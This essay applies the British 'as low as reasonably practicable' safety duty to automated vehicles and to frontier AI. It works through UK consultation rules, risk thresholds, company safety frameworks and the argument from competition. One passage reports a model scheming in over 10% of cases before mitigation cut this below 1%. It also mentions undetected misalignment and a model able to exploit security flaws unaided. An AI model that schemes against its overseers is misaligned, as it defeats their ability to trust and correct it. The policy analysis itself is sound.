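The government published a draft statement on 17 June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, the consultation closed on 9 September and the whole scheme should be working in the second half of 2027. There was no sign of a final statement by early December. Wilson (2026) reports in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* that Wayve and Uber have launched a supervised taxi service in London. If the supervisor watches the road, ready to intervene, the taxis are not travelling autonomously as the Act defines it.

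The draft has ten principles, such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early and taking care around pedestrians. The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the draft requires only an equivalent one. The government argues that nobody has a measurable definition of a higher standard, that a planned United Nations regulation uses the same standard as the draft, and that extra demands would delay the benefits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the draft as a sensible foundation.

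The standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The consultation cites research by the American company Waymo, whose vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The government accepts that this mainly shows the vehicles doing better than average drivers, and on American roads.

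The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It reasoned that early British services will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and that collision figures are available only after the authorisation decision. This reasoning is fair, since it takes many trips to show that the rate of a rare harm is below a limit.

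Assessors will look at behaviour instead. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in the draft, because a machine can drive well in every test and then make a mistake that no careful person would make. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following a bus with a flexible joint in the middle and drove into it because the software tracked the front half and ignored the back half. The minister must report every year on how authorised vehicles perform, which should reveal such faults, but only after they have occurred on the road.

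### Four ways to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough

ALARP is one of several tests that a regulator could apply. Another, used for railways, requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. A third, positive risk balance, requires fewer crashes overall than human drivers have. A fourth requires the absence of unreasonable risk. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, defines unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The planned UN regulation also uses this test.

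Suppose average drivers in one city seriously injure 10 people per 10 million miles, and an older driverless shuttle injures 5. Vehicle A injures 4, and a £300 sensor would reduce that to 2. Vehicle B injures 8, and its maker has already done everything reasonably practicable.

| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a comparable existing system | passes | fails |
| Better than human drivers on balance | passes | passes |
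| No unreasonable risk | probably passes | depends on who judges |
| ALARP | fails until the company fits the sensor | meets the duty, though the risk may still be unacceptable |

Only ALARP takes account of the sensor. But ALARP alone would not stop Vehicle B from replacing the shuttle, which is safer.

Another weakness of positive risk balance is that it can be achieved by making people in cars much safer at the expense of pedestrians. Koopman and Widen give the example of vehicles that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. If a country had 1,000 road deaths a year, 200 of them pedestrians, it would then have 500, of whom 400 were pedestrians. To prevent this, the draft British principles call for vehicles to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

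Koopman and Widen would redefine safety as meeting a set of constraints, which could include positive risk balance, limits for individuals and rules about fairness. This definition deals well with the pedestrian example and resembles a CMDP with many budgets. They also expect engineers to keep learning from vehicles in use, so a company would have to respond to new dangers. But their definition doesn't clearly require a company to look for cheap improvements once the vehicle meets every constraint.

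### Too rigorous and too lax

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, comment briefly on ALARP in an appendix while discussing a British military safety standard. They say it can seem too strict for new technology, because it requires practicable improvements even after the risk is no longer unreasonable. They say it can also seem too lax, because an immature technology may have no practicable way to reach a level of risk that people would accept.

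The ceiling in HSE's framework addresses the second complaint because it applies even when no further risk reduction is practicable. The military standard likewise defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable harm.

However, HSE's ceiling is too high to be much use for vehicles. Road accidents kill about 1,600 people a year in Great Britain, or roughly 1 in 40,000 of the population. If machines replaced every driver and were four times as dangerous, the average person's risk would only just reach the public ceiling of 1 in 10,000. Koopman and Widen are therefore right that ALARP needs something stricter alongside it, and a comparison with careful human drivers would be strict enough. The Automated Vehicles Act could set that ceiling, while the 1974 Act imposes the duty to keep improving safety once risk is below it.

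The gross disproportion test partly resolves the complaint about rigour, but delay is a harder problem. Suppose a self-driving fleet would kill four people a year, and the human drivers it replaced would kill ten. If the company waited six months for an improvement that cut the fleet's deaths to 3.8 a year, three more people would die in the meantime, and the improvement would take 15 years to save as many. By HSE's reasoning about railway fares, the company might not have to count those three deaths, so a strict inspector might insist that it wait. A sensible reading of the duty would let the company start and add the improvement later, as Lord Justice Tucker thought a mine owner might secure the most urgent roads first.

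### Decisions the policy cannot make

Before training starts, the company has already made choices that limit how safe any policy can be. Let x stand for a complete design, including the sensors, the training data and the area where the vehicle may drive. Let π_x be the policy that training produces for that design. The company's problem is then the earlier comparison of sacrifice S and remaining harm H, with the policy added:

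minimise S(x) + F × H(x, π_x)

The training algorithm adjusts π_x but treats x as fixed. Training can teach a policy to slow down when the camera image is poor, but it can't supply a better camera, collect recordings of children near schools or withdraw the whole service. A company could use another program to recommend sensors, but somebody would still have to pay for them.

The duty also needs someone who must justify those choices and can be punished for getting them wrong. A fine takes money from the company that chose the training objective, whereas a penalty in training only changes the policy's parameters. The company's burden of justification is heaviest before authorisation, when it must persuade the minister that the vehicle passes. To withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement, the minister must be satisfied that something is wrong. Under the 1974 Act, by contrast,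 the burden stays with the employer.

A deployed policy keeps the same objective until someone changes it, even if a much better sensor goes on sale. The Automated Vehicles Act, however, lets the minister revise the safety principles, and a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objects. The self-driving test refers to whichever version is in force, so a stricter one would apply to vehicles already on the road. The job of noticing better techniques therefore falls mostly to the government, whereas ALARP gives it to each company, which usually learns of them first.

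The Department for Transport has asked when a software change should need a new authorisation. Companies will put off fixing faults if every change needs one, but if none does, a bad update could reach every vehicle. In templates for safety arguments written for a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) separate the question of whether a proposed change is adequate from whether engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly. A company could use the same division to approve small, well-tested fixes quickly.

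### Decisions no organisation can review

A vehicle that adjusts its speed ten times a second makes 288,000 choices in an eight-hour day. Most of them trade a little risk for a little progress. No safety committee could examine them all, and an inspector could look at only a tiny sample.

The best argument against treating ALARP purely as a matter for organisations is that a policy whose objective doesn't weigh harm against progress may use up its whole safety budget to save a few seconds. Fixed rules, such as a lower speed limit beside parked cars, help with the most predictable dangers, but the vehicle must still determine how far below the limit to drive when a ball rolls into the road.

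Stopping is not always safe. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews. In many such cases, a vehicle had stopped because it couldn't handle the situation safely. These stops would count as successes under an objective that counts only the vehicle's own collisions. The company has to decide that blocking a fire engine counts as harm, and the driving policy then has to get the vehicle past or out of the way.

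### Choosing a speed past parked cars

Suppose a vehicle drives along 100 metres of street with cars parked on both sides, where a child might step out. At 20 mph, the chance of killing someone on each pass is 1 in 400 million. With £2 million as the value of preventing a death, that is an expected harm of half a penny. Assume that the risk rises with the fourth power of speed, a common rule of thumb for fatal crashes, and that a second of travelling time is worth 0.5p. The last three columns add the value of the time to the harm multiplied by the disproportion factor F:

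| Speed | Value of time | Expected harm | Total, F = 1 | Total, F = 3 | Total, F = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 11.2p | 0.03p | 11.2p | 11.3p | 11.5p |
| 15 mph | 7.5p | 0.16p | 7.6p | 7.9p | 9.0p |
| 20 mph | 5.6p | 0.50p | 6.1p | 7.1p | 10.6p |
| 25 mph | 4.5p | 1.22p | 5.7p | 8.1p | 16.7p |
| 30 mph | 3.7p | 2.53p | 6.3p | 11.3p | 29.0p |

The policy chooses 25 mph if F is 1, 20 mph if F is 3 and 15 mph if F is 10. In practice it would also update the risk during the drive, slowing down if it detected children on the pavement.

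A driver who picks 20 mph from this table, without any calculation, acts as if preventing a death were worth between about £3.1 million and £10.9 million, because a lower value would favour 25 mph and a higher one 15 mph. Some people will dislike a machine that puts a price on a child's life, but leaving the price out of its objective would only make the implied price harder to find.

If the company has 10,000 vehicles and each makes 60,000 such passes a year, the fleet makes 600 million passes and, at 20 mph, kills an average of 1.5 people a year. Suppose a new sensor could spot feet beneath the parked cars and halve the risk at every speed. If each sensor costs £1,500 and lasts five years, equipping the fleet costs £3 million a year. At 20 mph the sensors would prevent 0.75 deaths a year, at a cost of £4 million per death prevented. That is twice the value of preventing a death, so if the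 company must spend up to three times that value, it must fit the sensors.

If the company then retrains the policy with the same prices, the vehicle speeds up. With the new sensor and F at 3, the total is 6.30p at 25 mph and 6.34p at 20 mph, so the policy drives at 25 mph. Deaths rise from 1.5 to about 1.8 a year, even though the company bought the sensor to save lives. The company needs a rule against giving up safety it has already achieved, as was also needed for the Safety Gym agent that used a better technique to earn more reward. Holding the vehicle to 20 mph on this street reduces deaths to 0.75 a year.

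The policy therefore chooses a speed for each pass, within the speed limit and any lower cap the company has set. The company sets F, chooses the sensor, supplies the map that shows where the schools are, and checks whether the fleet's total harm is going down. It can also keep its vehicles off the street when school ends. The regulator checks that the result is at least as safe as careful human driving. The speeds need not be the same, since a vehicle that reacts faster may be as safe at 20 mph as a person is at 18.

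If a vehicle hit a child there, the regulator could ask for its speed and braking records, the sensor trials, and the company's reasons for choosing that value of F. The company might retrain the policy within days, but in a prosecution under the 1974 Act it would still have to prove that fitting the sensor earlier had not been reasonably practicable.

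## Risk thresholds for frontier AI

A self-driving car company can count its crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, also worry about disasters that have never happened, such as terrorists making a biological weapon with a model's help. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they adequately reduced it. They could define these thresholds by estimated risk or by other measures, such as what a model can do.

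*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a weapon, at which a company must add safeguards. Risk thresholds address harm directly, but estimates of harm are unreliable, and capabilities are easier to test. The paper therefore advises companies to define risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

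### From a risk limit to a capability test

Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm. It estimates that five groups a year attempt such an attack, that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding alone, and that expert advice would raise this to 1 in 10,000. A model that gave the advice freely would add

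5 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.00045 attacks per year

or about 1 in 2,200. To meet the limit, safeguards would have to stop at least 78% of the groups from getting the advice. The capability threshold is the ability to give such advice, and 78% is the standard for the safeguards. From then on, the company can test the model and its safeguards without estimating the chance of an attack each time.

If 20 groups a year were trying instead of five, the safeguards would have to stop 94% of them. An error in the risk estimate therefore carries over into the capability threshold, where it is harder to notice, so Koessler and colleagues say that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

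They favor setting a limit beforehand because a company that waits for the estimate can always persuade itself that the result is acceptable. They also argue that a risk threshold leaves companies free to invent better safeguards. But like any fixed budget, the limit gives the company no reason to stop 95% of the groups instead of 78%, even if that would cost almost nothing more.

### What other industries do

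In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Copying works fairly well for individual risk, where many use 1 in a million a year, but much less well for large accidents. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 a year, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. An AI company could therefore cite precedents that differ by a factor of 100,000.

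The effect of a limit also depends on which risks it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same as the old limits combined. An AI company that added a limit for a new category of risk without tightening the others would allow itself more total risk.

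In their survey, Koessler and colleagues describe ALARP as a common rule for the middle of three tiers, with examples from nuclear power, spaceflight and shipping. They note that it may keep companies reducing risk, but that critics find it vague and blame it for excessive caution and less innovation. Koessler and colleagues also make the common mistake of ending the duty at the lower threshold. They don't single out ALARP as the right rule for AI, and mention alternatives such as using the best available technology or getting the consent of the people affected.

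A regulator setting a fixed safety budget can allow for the expense of safeguards by loosening the limit, or it can leave the limit alone and require risks beneath it to be kept as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The first method builds today's prices into the limit, which will be too loose once safeguards become cheaper. The ALARP duty becomes stricter as prices fall, without anyone revising the limit.

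### Four frameworks and no numerical limit on risk

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies had begun to set capability thresholds but had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. The same is true of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (July 2025) also rely mainly on capabilities. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

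| Framework | What triggers action | Numerical limit on risk | Standard for safeguards | Further reduction once the standard is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Abilities such as significantly helping people make biological weapons | None | "A strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely | Public goals, but no general duty |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in a tracked area, such as cybersecurity | None | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | No general duty |
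| Google DeepMind | "Critical Capability Levels" | None | A safety case that the company's own reviewers accept | No general duty |
| EU code | Risk tiers that each company defines, mainly by capability | None in the code itself | Risk must be "acceptable", with a safety margin | No general duty |

Anthropic's "strong argument" is a recommendation for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Its firm promises are narrower, such as keeping its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are now.

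The policy comes closest to ALARP in how it responds to rivals' safeguards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could implement at similar or lower cost, the company promises "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model. This resembles the British use of relevant good practice. But ALARP also requires safeguards that nobody has tried, and ones that would cost Anthropic more than they cost its rival, unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

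Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it describes as ambitious but achievable. One was to build a system that finds ways around the company's weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside testers it rewards for this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals can improve safety, but the company chooses them and doesn't have to show that the measures it left out would have been grossly disproportionate.

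In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Reaching that level requires stronger safeguards, but an outsider can't tell from "sufficiently minimize" how strong they must be. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally give no "level of assurance". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026.

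Feakins and colleagues give an example of where such a standard could let a developer stop reducing risk. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models, reported cutting a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues treat the remaining scheming as a risk the developer may decide to accept. Under ALARP, the developer would first have to ask what it would take to cut the rate from 1% to 0.1%.

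The AI Act provides that measures under codes of practice "shall be proportionate to the risks" and take account of their severity and probability. This standard is closer to Fingleton's proposed test for nuclear sites than to gross disproportion, and it does not set an acceptable level of risk.

### When the worst outcome has no upper limit

Applying ALARP numerically requires putting a value on the harm a measure would prevent. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". The expected harm would then be infinite at any probability above zero. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may deploy a system once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

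To refuse a safety measure, the developer would have to show that the sacrifice exceeds the expected harm prevented multiplied by the disproportion factor. If the harm is infinite, that product is infinite for even a tiny reduction in its probability. No finite sacrifice could then be grossly disproportionate, so the developer would have to adopt every measure that helped at all, including never building the system. The test also couldn't rank measures, since reductions of 1 in 100 and 1 in a trillion would both be worth an infinite amount. If delay carried its own chance of extinction, perhaps because AI could have prevented a pandemic, both sides of the comparison would be infinite and the test would give no answer.

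ALARP can set a limit on safety spending if the harm is enormous but finite. If each death is valued at £2 million, the deaths of 8 billion people come to £16 quadrillion. Reducing the probability by 1 in a billion is then worth £16 million, and a company with a disproportion factor of 10 would have to spend up to £160 million on it. That is demanding, but the company may stop there. The calculation leaves out people who would have been born later, and including ten times as many of them as are alive today would multiply every figure by 11. ALARP provides a limit only after somebody has decided to put a finite value on the harm.

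Feakins and colleagues may have meant ALARP as inspectors usually apply it, through good practice and judgement rather than calculation. That would allow a developer to stop reducing risk at some point. But established good practice comes from long experience with a hazard, and nobody has that experience with AI systems that could cause a catastrophe.

### A cap on the probability

A hard cap limits the chance of catastrophe to a small number, as the aviation rule does for failures that would bring down an aircraft. It doesn't require multiplying that chance by the harm, so it works even if nobody can put a value on the harm.

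The level of the cap still has to be set. For an event that would kill everyone, a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year would put every person in the world exactly at HSE's ceiling for the public, and the expected toll would be 800,000 deaths a year. At 1 in a million, HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk, the expected toll would still be 8,000 deaths a year. Extending the Canvey Island line to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year, though the line wasn't designed for events of that size.

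Whoever sets the cap must also decide whether it applies to each model or to all models together. If each new model may add a risk of 1 in 100,000, and five companies each release four models a year, the total added risk is about 1 in 5,000 a year. A cap on the total would have to be divided among the companies, and each company's share would shrink whenever another joined.

The British arrangement would also require risks below the cap to be made as low as reasonably practicable, using a large but finite value for the harm. The cap would protect people if that value were too low.

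### Estimates with little data behind them

Ordinary testing cannot show that a model meets a cap on catastrophic risk of, for example, 1 in a million. By the 3/n rule, that would take 3 million independent trials without harm, and nobody can run trials that risk a real catastrophe.

Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable risk estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds. There are few past incidents, and companies know what their models can do but know less than governments about the people who might misuse them. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to split a biological attack into steps, from the idea to the release, and have a different expert estimate the probability of each. This makes it harder to steer the overall estimate toward a convenient number, but multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If five experts each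 give half the true probability for their step, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true value.

Some risk estimates use words instead of numbers. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". One reader might take that to mean 5% and another 0.1%, a fiftyfold difference.

ALARP can sometimes be applied when estimates of harm are too uncertain for a risk threshold to be usable. Suppose a filter for dangerous questions costs £10 million a year and would halve the harm from one kind of attack. Estimates of that harm range from £1 million to £1 billion a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the filter is compulsory if the harm is at least £2 million a year, so the company should fit it under almost any of the estimates. If the rule were a threshold of £50 million a year, the company couldn't tell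 whether the harm was above or below it.

### People who bear the risk without the benefit

Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether it believes its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. This test compares total benefits with total risks, so an activity can pass even if one group gets the benefits and another bears the risks.

Suppose a model is worth £100 a year to each of a billion users, and adds a 1 in 10 million yearly risk of death for all 8 billion people. The benefits are £100 billion a year. The expected harm is 800 deaths a year, or £1.6 billion at £2 million per death, so the benefits are more than 60 times the harm. But 700 of those deaths would be among people who never use the model. Suppose also that a safeguard costing £2 billion a year would halve the risk, preventing £0.8 billion of harm. Its cost is 2.5 times the harm it prevents, so with a disproportion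 factor of 3, ALARP requires the safeguard. A company that only had to show that total benefits exceed total risks could leave it out.

Each person's risk in this example is a tenth of HSE's broadly acceptable level, so a limit on individual risk wouldn't help the non-users either. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, because companies now set them implicitly when they decide to develop or release a model. That is a good argument, but a regulator in one country isn't accountable to most of the people a frontier model could harm.

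### Rivals who would go ahead anyway

Developers cite competition to justify a weaker duty. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and promised a pause if the company couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges this situation has not yet arisen.

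*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI similarly reserved the right to change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and first check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's chief executive applies the argument to countries as well as companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that declining to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also argues that companies need to slow down.

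Critics see competition as a reason for a stronger duty. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on in important decisions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reply to Amodei, adds that Anthropic draws other companies into a race by trying to stay ahead. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if each company treats its rivals' future systems as part of the background risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

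Suppose five developers each independently create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Each can say that the other four already make the chance 3.9%, and that its own model only raises it to 4.9%. If all five accepted that reasoning, none of them would reduce the risk they create. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each developer's 1% is also 100 times HSE's ceiling for the public.

The competition argument combines two claims that the ALARP comparison separates. The first is that safeguards lose the company business. This lost income counts as a sacrifice, to be weighed against the reduction in risk. The second is that safeguards would achieve little because a rival would cause the harm anyway, which is true of some safeguards but not others. A filter does remove less risk if attackers can switch to a rival's unprotected model, at least until the rival adds a filter too. But better monitoring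 of the models a company uses internally reduces that company's risk whatever its rivals do. The argument is strongest against a long pause, since rivals could use the time to overtake. Competition may therefore justify refusing a long pause, but it doesn't justify a weaker duty for every other safeguard.

Anthropic's commitments don't follow this division. In two situations, it commits to delaying a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards are not yet as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless competitors, when the total risk may be highest, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

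These conditions may soon matter. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

Recent decisions suggest that companies can accept more expense and delay for safety than the competition argument implies. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. For 14 days after training each new frontier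 model, the company won't use that model for research on making future AI more capable.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate and thinks developers should stop altogether. Over six generations of models, these waiting periods would total only 84 days. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a future law, which would bring the total to roughly 12 to 18 months. The difference fits the argument that a company can accept a longer delay if its rivals must too, but it also means Anthropic thinks the safer waiting period is at least four times as long as the one it has adopted.

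A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the problem within one country. Under the 1974 Act, for example, a British factory that guards its machines doesn't compete with British rivals that may legally leave theirs unguarded. Developers would still face foreign rivals, as British factories do. But Mowshowitz reports and shares Amodei's view that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. If so, an American developer would struggle to show that Chinese competition made an ordinary safeguard impracticable.
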